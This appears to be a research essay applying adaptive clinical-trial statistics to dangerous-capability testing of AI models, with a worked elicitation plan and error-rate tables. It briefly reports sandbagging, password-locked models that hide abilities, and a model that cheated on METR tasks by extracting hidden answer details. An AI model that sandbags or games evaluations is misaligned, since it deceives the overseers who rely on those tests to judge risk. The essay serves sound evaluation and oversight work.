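METR also suggests that, once a score reaches a level of concern, a developer would often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards, because the protocol is a rough early warning. METR warns that developers would be under pressure to design tests that gave the result they wanted, so it recommends that independent experts scrutinise any replacement.

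### From automated tests to deep dives at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also combines a test that takes little effort with a more thorough one. The framework covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold.

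OpenAI runs automated tests often, because it releases models often, and holds occasional "deep dives" led by experts to check that the automated tests are working. In a two-stage adaptive design, a set score on the automated tests would always trigger a deep dive, but OpenAI describes the deep dives as periodic. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend anything from approving a release to further evaluation, much like a trial's monitoring committee with a great deal of latitude, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

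In August 2026, OpenAI went through something like the two stages with its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. By September 1, it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

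In this case, OpenAI looked more closely after the first tests gave an alarming result. A rule that sent only high scorers for deeper study would miss a model that did badly on the automated tests because nobody had given it the right tools. Periodic deep dives might catch it, but only if the experts tried new tools rather than just asking the old questions more carefully.

The framework does address one reason for a misleadingly low score, a form of sandbagging in which a model is able and inclined to do worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI's listed response is to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. This commits OpenAI to trying harder in response to a finding, but the framework doesn't state how much evidence of sandbagging would be enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,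 a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI also regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. That is sensible, but a developer with a lower bound of 40 percent and a threshold of 50 percent still needs a margin or another round of elicitation to tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. A rule requiring a stated amount of elicitation before each review would fit naturally into this process.

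European rules set a standard of quality instead. Carro and colleagues summarise the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks. Unlike METR's fixed computing budget, this standard keeps up with new methods without having to be rewritten. But a company could use the best available method, stop after one attempt, and still meet the standard.

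### When to fine-tune

METR is the most definite about fine-tuning, because it asks for some before the tester has seen any results. It gives no score or type of failure that would require more. When the tester works on trade-offs and real failures, she decides whether to train the model further or improve the scaffolding.

Other sources give fine-tuning less prominence. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a commentator's list of good practices for developers, includes training on similar tasks only as a bonus. The AI Security Institute's summary doesn't list fine-tuning among its techniques. Vaccaro mentions it as a source of bias, because a researcher could test both a fine-tuned model and the original and report whichever gave the result she expected.

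There are good reasons to require basic fine-tuning from everyone, as METR does. Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the original training, and small amounts will probably remove ethical refusals. A tester who waited for a sign that the model needed it might also wait too long, since a model that has never learned to use a tool can look much like one that couldn't learn to.

But basic training in following instructions may not reach an ability that a model is hiding, as the experiments in the previous section suggest. A rule for reaching one would have to specify when the tester moves from general training to training on examples of the dangerous task, and METR's guidelines don't. They do include a way to check whether the tester has done enough, which is to run the whole procedure on a password-locked model and see whether it scores the same as it would without the lock. METR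 recommends this check as an ideal but does not require it.

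## Which wrong conclusion should a capability test guard against?

A dangerous capability test should guard mainly against wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold, since that conclusion usually favours the developer. In a drug trial, the sponsor gains from a false claim that the drug works, and the boundaries and fixed weights described earlier limit that mistake. Using them unchanged in a capability test would mostly protect developers from a false finding that their model is above the threshold.

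### Who has to prove what

Drug regulators assume a drug does nothing until the sponsor produces data that would be unlikely if that were true. If the trial is too small or badly run, the drug usually stays off the market. The ICH calls controlling false claims of benefit "an essential element" of regulators' decisions. The FDA also wants sponsors to assess the risk of wrongly concluding that a drug does not work, but sponsors have their own reasons to avoid that mistake.

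If testers start by assuming that a model lacks an ability, a poor test helps the developer. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and the model solves 3 tasks out of 10. This result doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model is below the threshold either. A model that could solve half of all such tasks would solve three or fewer of ten about 17 percent of the time. Testers can reverse the burden of proof by assuming that the model reaches the threshold until the data make this unlikely, which gives the developer a reason to pay for more tasks. METR's example protocol already does this by treating a model as above the threshold until the whole confidence interval lies below it.

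More tasks reduce the role of luck, but they can't make up for poor elicitation. *Declare and Justify* proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind a test, including that elicitation was adequate, and justify each one to outside experts. If the experts find the justification inadequate, development should stop under this proposal. The paper concedes that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. A regulator who applied the proposal strictly might therefore have to stop most frontier development, while one who applied it loosely would need some other standard for how much elicitation is enough.

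### False alarms, and developers who want high scores

A tester who never cleared any model would never clear a dangerous one, so testers also have to limit false alarms. A false alarm can delay a useful product and lead the developer to add safeguards that block legitimate work, such as a company's security staff testing their own network. If false alarms are common, people may also stop taking real alarms seriously.

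Suppose a tester sets the threshold at 50 percent and clears a model only if it solves 41 or fewer of 100 tasks. She would have about a 4 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model that can solve half of such tasks, and about a 38 percent chance of failing to clear one that can solve only 40 percent. With 400 tasks, she could keep the first risk at 5 percent and cut the second to about 1 percent.

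Sometimes the developer wants a high score, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3. A claim that a model can do something useful resembles a claim that a drug works, so the usual burden of proof in drug trials suits it. A company that sells a model for finding flaws in its customers' software could use the same hacking tasks in its advertising, where it would want a high score, and in its safety report, where it would want a low one. A regulator could ask for an explanation whenever the advertised score is higher.

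### A trial built around a possible harm

Some drug trials also have to show that a harm is absent. In 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Doctors then saw cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. There was about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. Merck was developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it did not carry a similar risk.

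Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, describe the resulting Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST), largely from Merck's point of view. Investigators randomly assigned infants to the vaccine or a placebo and followed them for at least 42 days after each dose. The main measure was the relative risk, which is the risk of intussusception with the vaccine divided by the risk with the placebo. The vaccine had to meet two requirements:

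- During the trial, the number of cases among vaccinated infants could not reach a boundary set in advance, where the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk would lie wholly above 1.
- At the end, the upper limit of that interval had to be 10 or less.

Merck planned to enrol 60,000 infants. If the result did not meet the end-of-trial requirement, Merck would enrol 10,000 more at a time, up to a total of 100,000.

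An independent board checked the boundary after every confirmed case, and the statisticians deliberately did not correct for these repeated looks. In a trial of a drug's benefit, uncorrected looks make a useless drug more likely to appear effective. In REST, they could only make the board more likely to stop a safe vaccine, which happened in 6 percent of the simulations. In return, the board would almost certainly have stopped a vaccine that raised the risk sixfold or more, and it had an 85 to 91 percent chance of stopping one with RotaShield's pattern of risk.

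The end-of-trial requirement put the burden of proof on Merck. The planners expected about eight cases among 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. Four cases in each arm would have met the requirement, but five with the vaccine and three with the placebo would not have, even though so small a difference could easily be due to chance. The data from 60,000 infants did not meet the requirement, and Merck enrolled another 10,000.

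The final count was six cases with the vaccine and five with the placebo. *Clinical Review of New Biologics License Application STN #125122 RotaTeq* (Tiernan, 2006) gives a relative risk of 1.2, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.0. Adjusting for the sequential design raises the relative risk to 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Both upper limits are below 10, and the FDA's reviewer recommended approval. The statisticians did not have to correct for the repeated checks for harm, but they did have to correct for Merck having more than one chance to show safety. METR's correction for rerunning the tasks serves the same purpose.

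REST ruled out a tenfold risk but not a smaller one. Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Approves Required Revised Labeling for RotaTeq* reports that later surveillance found 1 to 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, and that the FDA changed the label. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* cites studies of RotaTeq and a rival vaccine that found a four- to sixfold risk in the week after the first dose, and adds that the trials could not have detected a risk of that size. The extra risk was still roughly a tenth of RotaShield's, and RotaTeq prevented about three-quarters of the illness caused by the rotavirus strains it targets. A capability report should publish the upper limit along with the verdict, because "below the threshold" could mean well below it or just under it.

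### Two trials that stopped early

Stopping a trial for futility depends on a forecast of how it will end. The trials of aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, show how such a forecast can go wrong. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) reviews the futility decision. Biogen, the sponsor, ran two almost identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in all. It planned a futility analysis once about half the patients had reached the main 78-week assessment.

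The rule used conditional power, which is the chance that a trial will succeed given its data so far and an assumed effect for the rest of the trial. A trial could stop if its conditional power was below 20 percent. The planners based the assumed effect on a single estimate that combined the results of both trials.

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline in patients, data to December 2018 | 18% less | 15% more |
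| Conditional power with the combined effect | 12% | 0% |
| Conditional power with each trial's own effect | 59% | 0% |
| Decline in patients, data to March 2019 | 22% less | 2% more |

Both trials fell below 20 percent under the planned calculation. The monitoring committee recommended stopping them, and Biogen did so in March 2019. After analysing the additional data, Biogen decided that EMERGE could support an application for approval. The figures of 59 and 0 percent come from a recalculation that the FDA requested afterwards.

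Combining the trials is sensible if the drug works equally well in both, since the combined estimate is more precise. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated how often a trial of a drug that works as well as hoped would still fall below 20 percent. This happens 9.2 percent of the time with one trial and 4.6 percent of the time with two trials and a combined estimate. If the drug works in one trial and does nothing in the other, the trial where it works falls below 20 percent about 17 percent of the time. The rule also assumed that later patients would respond like earlier ones, but protocol changes had allowed more patients to reach a higher dose, and this affected more people in EMERGE than in ENGAGE.

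Gallo and Roychoudhury argue that a futility threshold should be a signal to look harder, and that the committee could have let the trials run a little longer to see whether the difference lasted. They don't say that the committee was wrong, since it may have had information that they lack. The episode also doesn't show that aducanumab works. According to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, ten of the FDA's 11 advisers voted against it and one abstained, but the FDA approved it in June 2021. Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* reports that the agency's own statisticians dissented. Continuing the trials might have settled the question.

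A capability tester can make the same mistake by averaging the gains from different methods. Suppose that three new prompts added nothing and one round of fine-tuning added 12 points. The average gain is 3 points, so she would stop under a rule that required an average gain of at least 5 points, although more fine-tuning might add many more points. Unlike Biogen, she can resume the next day if she notices the mistake.

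### The best of several scaffolds

A tester who keeps the best of several scaffolds will tend to overestimate it, as a sponsor does with the best of several doses. Suppose that she tries eight scaffolds on 50 separate tasks each, and that with every one of them the model can solve 30 percent of such tasks. A typical score will be about 6.5 points away from 30 by luck, and the highest of the eight will average about 39 percent. Any one scaffold has an 8.5 percent chance of scoring at least 40 percent, so the chance that at least one does is

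1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51

If the threshold is 40 percent, she will raise a false alarm about half the time. She can correct this by rerunning the winner on held-out tasks, where it will average 30 percent. The exaggerated score would favour the sponsor in a drug trial or a developer advertising its model, but in a dangerous capability test it errs towards caution.

The best scaffold an evaluator tried may be much worse than the best one that exists. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5 percent of one type of software flaw in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

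These two errors don't cancel out. The tester can calculate the first from the number of scaffolds and tasks, and reduce it by adding tasks. Adding tasks doesn't reduce the second error, which depends on what she left out.

### Below the threshold under every method

Suppose the tester has eight methods and wants to claim that the model's true success rate is below 50 percent with each of them. She tries each method on 100 tasks and makes the claim only if every score is 41 or lower. In a drug trial with eight doses, the sponsor would have to correct for eight chances of a lucky result. The tester doesn't need to, because one lucky result isn't enough to support her claim.

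The claim is false only if the model can solve at least half of such tasks with one of the methods, say method C. To make the false claim, she would have to see a score of 41 or lower with C as well as with the other seven:

P(false claim) = P(all eight score 41 or lower) ≤ P(C scores 41 or lower) ≤ 4.4%

The other methods can only make the false claim less likely, so the limit is the same however many methods she tests. It also holds if she uses the same tasks for all the methods, since the scores don't need to be independent. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The hypothesis to reject is a union (the model reaches the threshold with the first method, or the second, and so on), and she rejects it only if she rejects every part in its own test.

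Requiring all eight methods to pass causes more false alarms. If the model can solve 40 percent of the tasks with every method, a single method passes 62 percent of the time, but all eight pass only about 2 percent of the time if each is tested on separate tasks. With 400 tasks per method, all eight pass about 94 percent of the time. The developer can therefore reduce false alarms by testing more, which is a good incentive to give it.

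Dropping methods early makes a false claim more likely. Suppose the tester abandons any method that solves fewer than 8 of its first 20 tasks, then reports that the model is below the threshold with every method she tried. A method that can solve half of the tasks would be abandoned 13 percent of the time. Sometimes it would pass this check but score 41 or lower overall, so the total chance of a false claim rises from about 4 to about 16 percent. A drug sponsor can drop dose B for any reason because it will make no claim about B, but the tester's claim includes the methods she dropped.

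She can still save some effort if she counts stopping early as a separate test. She could abandon a method early only if it solves 5 or fewer of the first 20 tasks, and otherwise conclude that it falls short only if it solves 40 or fewer out of 100. A method that reaches the threshold would wrongly fail the first check 2.1 percent of the time and the second at most 2.8 percent, so the total error rate stays below 5 percent.

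The claim also covers each method only when it is used alone. If eight methods each solve 30 percent of the tasks, and their successes are independent, an attacker who tries all eight will solve about 94 percent. The tester should therefore count "try all eight in turn" as a ninth method, at least where an attacker has the resources to do this.

### Does more elicitation only raise scores?

Individual changes to elicitation can lower a score. For example, Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none. Yet the case for requiring more elicitation usually assumes that it can't lower a score.

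Trying more scaffolds can't make the best available one worse, provided that the tester keeps the old ones. But she has to identify the best one from noisy scores. Suppose the model can solve 40 percent of the tasks with her old scaffold and 30 percent with each of seven new ones, and she tries all eight on 50 development tasks each. One of the new scaffolds will score highest about 45 percent of the time. She will then use it on the held-out tasks and report about 30 percent, instead of the 40 percent she would have reported if she had tried only the old one.

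She can limit this risk by using more development tasks, or by testing several of the best set-ups on the held-out tasks, always including the original one. If she claims that the model is below the threshold with all of them, she doesn't have to correct for the extra set-ups.

### Methods nobody tried

No statistical correction can cover a method that isn't on the list. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but not what it can't, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's limit. A failed search is still informative. If the methods came in random order of quality, the chance that the next one would beat the best of the first *n* would be 1/(*n* + 1), or 11 percent after eight methods and 2 percent after fifty. In practice the order isn't random, because testers try familiar methods first, and a new method may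 be unlike any already tried. The formula also doesn't estimate how much better the next method might be.

Barnett and Thiergart think a test for misuse by people could in principle be good enough, because the testers only have to do better than the attackers. Testers may have advantages the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. Those advantages largely disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government with a large budget. Testing what a model might do on its own initiative is harder, because the model may be able to use abilities that no human tester has managed to bring out.

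A capability tester needs a safety margin like METR's because a better method that nobody tried could make her claim false. A drug sponsor doesn't have this problem, because it claims only that the dose it tested works, which stays true even if an untried dose would work better.

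## What would a plan for adding scaffolding and fine-tuning look like?

A plan would list the levels of elicitation the tester must go through, the scores that let her stop, and the verdict she may report. Most of its structure can come from an adaptive trial. The main difference is that a sponsor may give up on a drug after poor early results, whereas a tester whose model scores poorly has to move to the next level of elicitation. She may stop early only if the model has reached the threshold.

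### Matching a trial to a test

| In an adaptive trial | In a capability test | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Strength of elicitation | There is no single scale and no maximum |
| Patients | Tasks, with several attempts at a task as repeated measurements | Tasks are few and are not a random sample |
| Control arm | The capability threshold | The threshold is a number that someone chose |
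| Interim analysis | The score on one block of held-out tasks | The tester may change the whole set-up afterwards |
| Enrichment | Concentrating on tasks nearest the threshold or nearest the threat | Narrowing the tasks changes what the score means |

Doses of a drug differ in one quantity, and side effects limit how high investigators can go. Elicitation has no single quantity to increase and no comparable limit. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to match the abilities of people who might misuse a model, and its examples of elicitation include computation during the test, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. Doubling the token limit and fine-tuning both raise the "dose", but they can't be measured in the same units. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI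 Safety and Security* (2025) adds that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear point at which to stop. The tester therefore has to define each level in the plan as a package of elicitation methods.

The match between patients and tasks is even looser. Investigators recruit patients from among people who have the disease, but nobody has a list of all the tasks an attacker might face, so testers write the ones they can think of and can grade, and they can't write very many. After METR (2026) enlarged its suite of software tasks in January, it had 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. With five tasks, one lucky success raises the score on them by 20 percentage points. A confidence interval from such a suite describes how the model would do on more tasks of the same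 kind, but the real threat may involve a different kind.

METR's example protocol suggests two partial remedies. One is to give less weight to tasks from the same family, because ten versions of one debugging puzzle provide less information than ten different puzzles. The other, which METR had not yet carried out, is to choose sets of tasks that differ from each other about as much as the test differs from the real world. The drop in score from one set to the next would give some idea of how well the result carries over to the real world.

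Extra attempts don't replace extra tasks, because they reduce only the chance variation within each task, not the variation that comes from which tasks the tester happened to have. Suppose a model always solves half of 60 tasks and never solves the other half. Ten attempts at each task produce 600 results, but the tester knows no more about whether the model would solve a 61st task than she did after one attempt at each.

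A tester can apply enrichment by difficulty or by subject. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends tasks at, or within a certain margin of, the level where an ability becomes dangerous. If that threshold concerns work that takes an expert a day, a hundred ten-minute exercises are not much use. To enrich by subject, a tester worried about attacks on power grids could concentrate on industrial control systems. She can choose tasks freely before the test, but if she narrows them after an interim result, she should use a property she recorded beforehand, such as how long a task takes a person. Keeping only the tasks the model failed would lower its score through selection alone. She also has to define each candidate score in advance, as a sponsor does with estimands, because the same model could score 25 percent on all the tasks and 40 percent on the day-long ones.

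### A worked plan

All the numbers in this example plan are invented. The threshold is a 50 percent success rate on hacking exercises that take a security expert about a day. The tester sorts 240 exercises by difficulty and splits them at random into 60 development tasks and three blocks of 60 that stay sealed until needed. The split has to be random because an easier second block would look like a gain from better elicitation.

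There are three levels of elicitation:

- Level 0 is a standard agent with a command line and a way to keep notes. The tester repairs it until refusals and software faults cause no more than one in ten failures on the development tasks.
- Level 1 adds scaffolding tailored to the model, including prompts, tools and memory.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning on worked solutions to tasks of the same kind.

At each level, the tester works on the development tasks, freezes her best set-up so far, and runs it once on each task in a new sealed block. She can then read the transcripts and add that block to her development tasks. By level 2 she has 180 development tasks, which helps because fine-tuning needs examples.

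| Successes out of 60 | After level 0 or 1 | After level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 or more | Report "above" and stop | Report "above" |
| 23 to 37 | Go on to the next level | Report "inconclusive" |
| 22 or fewer | Go on to the next level | Report "below" |

The cut-offs come from a 95 percent confidence interval (the Wilson interval, which suits proportions from small samples). It excludes 50 percent if the score is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it:

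1.96 × √(0.25/60) ≈ 0.127

The score must therefore be below 37.3 percent or above 62.7 percent, which means at most 22 successes or at least 38. Suppose the model solves 15 tasks at level 0, 23 at level 1 and 26 at level 2.

| Level | Successes | Score | 95% interval | Result under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 60 | 25% | 16% to 37% | Go on to level 1 |
| 1 | 23 of 60 | 38% | 27% to 51% | Go on to level 2 |
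| 2 | 26 of 60 | 43% | 32% to 56% | Inconclusive |

Without the plan, the tester could have stopped after level 0 and reported that the model was clearly below the threshold. The upper end of her interval, 37 percent, would have supported that conclusion. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the tasks, and the model later scored 43 percent with a better set-up.

With the burden of proof reversed, the developer has to treat an inconclusive model as above the threshold until more data settle the question. If the model kept scoring 26 out of 60, the number of tasks needed at level 2 would be

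n = 1.96² × 0.25 / (0.5 − 26/60)² ≈ 216

The tester would need about 156 more tasks, and the plan has to allow for them before she starts. If she just added them and tested again at the same level, a model that can solve exactly half the tasks would have two chances to score low by luck, and the risk of wrongly clearing it would rise to about 4.5 percent. She could instead lower the first cut-off at level 2 from 22 successes to 20 and save the rest of the error allowance for the second look. Level 2 would then need about 240 tasks, which is more than METR's entire suite, instead of 216.

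She shouldn't use a combination test on the three blocks. With equal weights, the combined score would be 3.9 standard errors below the threshold, and pooling the blocks gives 64 successes out of 180, with an interval of 29 to 43 percent. Either analysis would clear the model, because both average the weak agent at level 0 with the stronger one at level 2. The stages of a drug trial usually measure the same drug, but here the claim is about the best set-up she found, so she can use the earlier scores only to decide whether to go on.

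### How often the plan would be wrong

The table shows how the final block would turn out for models with different true success rates at level 2.

| True rate at level 2 | "Below" | "Inconclusive" | "Above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 65% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 95% | 2.6% |
| 60% | Under 0.1% | 65% | 35% |

The risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold is about 2.6 percent. The two earlier looks don't increase it, because they can end the test only with the verdict "above". If a model can solve 25 percent of the tasks with the standard agent and 50 percent after fine-tuning, a test of level 0 alone would wrongly clear it about 98 percent of the time.

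The plan clears a model with a true rate of 40 percent only about a third of the time. With 216 tasks at level 2, it would clear that model about 84 percent of the time. A developer who doesn't want to pay for more tasks could divide the same 180 differently. Since the first two levels can't clear a model, they could have 30 tasks each, leaving 120 for level 2. This would raise the chance of clearing the 40 percent model from 35 to about 61 percent and barely change the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold (about 2.8 percent). However, the test would be less likely to end early for a strong model.

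None of these figures allow for a better set-up than the one the tester had by level 2.

### Sequential tests of language models

A tester may not need to run a whole block. Several groups have adapted methods from clinical trials to stop a language model test once the answer is clear. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used Pocock's method and a software package that trial statisticians use. When they replayed the recorded results of 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points either way saved 80 percent of the cost. One of the stopping rules they list fits a capability test well. It ends the test once the score is confidently above or below a threshold.

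Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, it would have removed between 57 and 97 percent of the planned runs with little change in the scores. The savings are smaller in close cases. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that telling two similar models apart may take almost the whole benchmark. The same is true of a model close to its threshold, like the one in the example.

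Checking the data repeatedly makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, as it does ordinary tests. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once. They also tried using earlier models' answers to choose the most informative questions. Choosing questions at random worked better on some datasets, so a tester without earlier models' answers may not be at a disadvantage.

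The e-values described earlier would let the tester in the worked plan add tasks whenever she liked. She could start each level with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.2 for each failure and by 0.8 for each success, and report "below" at level 2 if it ever reached 40. After 26 successes and 34 failures, her stake would be

0.8^26 × 1.2^34 ≈ 1.5

At the same rate of success, she would need about 560 tasks to reach 40, compared with 240 under the plan with one extension. She would also need 17 or fewer successes in a block of 60, rather than 22. A planned extension is therefore better for a tester with few tasks.

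Most of this work takes the model's set-up as given and covers only how to decide when the tester has run enough questions. Arviv and colleagues' "diminishing returns" rule, for example, would stop at level 0 once more tasks no longer narrowed the interval around 25 percent, however much a better scaffold might add. Very low scores are also among the quickest to estimate precisely. Pilditch guards against stopping too soon on them by treating the interval as five times as wide when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, so that testing continues long enough to catch a rare success. None of his nine settings had a score low enough to need this safeguard, so he tested it separately. In a plan with levels, early stopping is safest at levels 0 and 1, where the tester responds to a precise low score by moving to the next level sooner, which saves tasks for level 2.

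Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, come closer to asking whether the tester has tried hard enough. They consider an auditor who looks for types of question on which a system does badly, choosing each new case based on the last. They test two hypotheses at once: that the system has no such weakness, and that the auditor's strategy will eventually find one. Rejecting the second hypothesis means only that the system has held up against this particular auditor. Zhou and colleagues prove that, given a large enough budget, it also shows the system has no such weakness if the strategy is sure to find any that exists. If the auditor is weak, rejecting the hypothesis is little evidence that the system has no weakness.

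A capability tester could make the same distinction by replacing "weakness" with "method that brings the model up to the threshold". A result of "below" after level 2 would then describe her search as much as the model. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations, but their method can't estimate a model's average score, because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases.

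### Other triggers for trying harder

In the worked plan, testers put every model below the "above" line through all three levels. This is simple to check but wasteful for a model that is far from dangerous. Testers could use other triggers instead.

One basis for deciding whether to stop is the size of the last gain, as in the stopping rule discussed earlier. In the example, level 1 added 13 points and level 2 added 5. But a difference between two blocks of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. If a new level truly raised the score from 35 to 45 percent, the measured gain would still be below 5 points about a quarter of the time, and a tester who stopped then would be responding to noise. The rule works better within a level, where the tester can run the old and new set-ups on the same development tasks, so differences in task difficulty cancel out.

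Another option is to move to the next level only if the model scores within 20 points of the 50 percent threshold. The model in the example was 25 points away at level 0, so the test would have ended there. A safe distance would have to exceed the largest gain that later levels might bring. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5 to 71 percent with a new scaffold, described earlier, suggests that this would exempt very few models from further testing. Distance is more useful for deciding how often to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that may test more often, or change its alert threshold, if rapid progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. A template for developers' safety frameworks from METR (2025) similarly includes trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations. A developer could use a light test to decide when to run the full plan, as long as the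 light test alone can't clear a model.

The tester could also look at why the model failed, as the worked plan does at level 0. METR's guidelines list other habits that testers can probably train away: the model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it, waits for approval that nobody will give, or gives up with most of its token budget unused. The guidelines also treat erratic results as a warning. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts at the same task, the tester should look for a fault before she averages them. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the sealed ones suggests the opposite problem, that she has fitted the set-up too closely to the development tasks.

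An agent's repeated attempts to stop may be another signal. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examined two models on long security tasks. After a burst of attempts to stop, the agent made no further progress in the same context (the text the model is working from) in 96 percent of cases for one model and more than 99 percent for the other. This is a good reason not to use more tokens on the same conversation, but it isn't evidence that the model has reached its limit. The plan could therefore require the tester to restart the agent from a summary before counting the task as a failure.

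Triggers based on failures have an advantage over triggers based on scores because they show what to fix. But they miss some methods. METR gives the example of a technique that improves a model's reasoning on everything, which a tester wouldn't think of by reading transcripts. It is probably safest to make the levels compulsory and use failures as triggers within each level.

### Budget caps and safety margins

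The plan also needs a minimum and a maximum for money and time, like the limits on the size of an adaptive trial. The minimum matters more here because it keeps the tester from giving up early. A plan might require at least 80 hours of staff time and $50,000 of computation at level 1 before the tester may open the second block, and cap each at three times its minimum. If she reaches the cap without finishing level 2, the verdict should be "inconclusive", not "below", because otherwise a developer could clear a model by running out of money.

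Google DeepMind's paper says the aim of elicitation is an effort comparable to a motivated attacker's. It says more effort would probably be too conservative and a poor use of resources, but leaves open how much is appropriate. A plan can't settle this, but it can state which attacker and budget the tester assumed.

Cutting the token budget is harmless in some cases if the rule for doing so is clear. METR's protocol allows the cut on harder tasks when the model is "obviously unlikely to succeed", but testers must decide what is obvious. A plan could allow it only for tasks that take a person at least 16 times as long as the longest task the model has solved.

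In the worked plan, a 10-point safety margin for untried methods would require the upper end of the interval to be below 40 percent, so the tester could report "below" only with 16 or fewer successes. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would then pass about 34 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent without the margin.

The 10-point margin can't replace testing at the higher levels. The model solved 15 tasks at level 0, so a tester who stopped there and relied on the margin would have cleared the model, but the next two levels added 18 points. METR suggests that testers later compare their projections with what the model turned out to be able to do. A developer that kept records of these comparisons could base its margin on its own past projection errors.

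### Why the plan has to fix the scoring

The score can depend on a choice the tester makes after seeing the results. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

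| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

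Drug trials have a comparable problem when something happens to a patient that disturbs the measurement. The patient may stop taking the drug, take another one to relieve the symptoms, or die. The ICH calls these intercurrent events, and since 2019 it has wanted sponsors to decide how they will treat them as part of defining the estimand. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) lists the five parts of the definition, which carry over to a capability test fairly easily:

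- The population is the set of tasks.
- The treatment is the model with a stated level of elicitation.
- The outcome is whether the model completes the task within its token limit.
- The rule for intercurrent events covers cheating, refusals and crashes.
- The summary is the percentage of tasks solved.

*Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) lists the ICH's five strategies for intercurrent events, three of which resemble METR's options. A sponsor can use the patient's final result regardless of the event, which is like counting a successful cheat as a success. It can count the event as a failure. Or it can estimate what would have happened without the event. Discarding a cheating run is a crude attempt at this, because the discarded tasks may not be typical. METR found that discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks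 that mattered most.

The verdict in the worked plan could depend on this choice. Suppose the model had solved 22 tasks honestly at level 2, cheated on 5 and failed the other 33.

| Treatment of the 5 cheats | Score | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 22 of 60 (37%) | 26% to 49% | Below |
| Discarded | 22 of 55 (40%) | 28% to 53% | Inconclusive |
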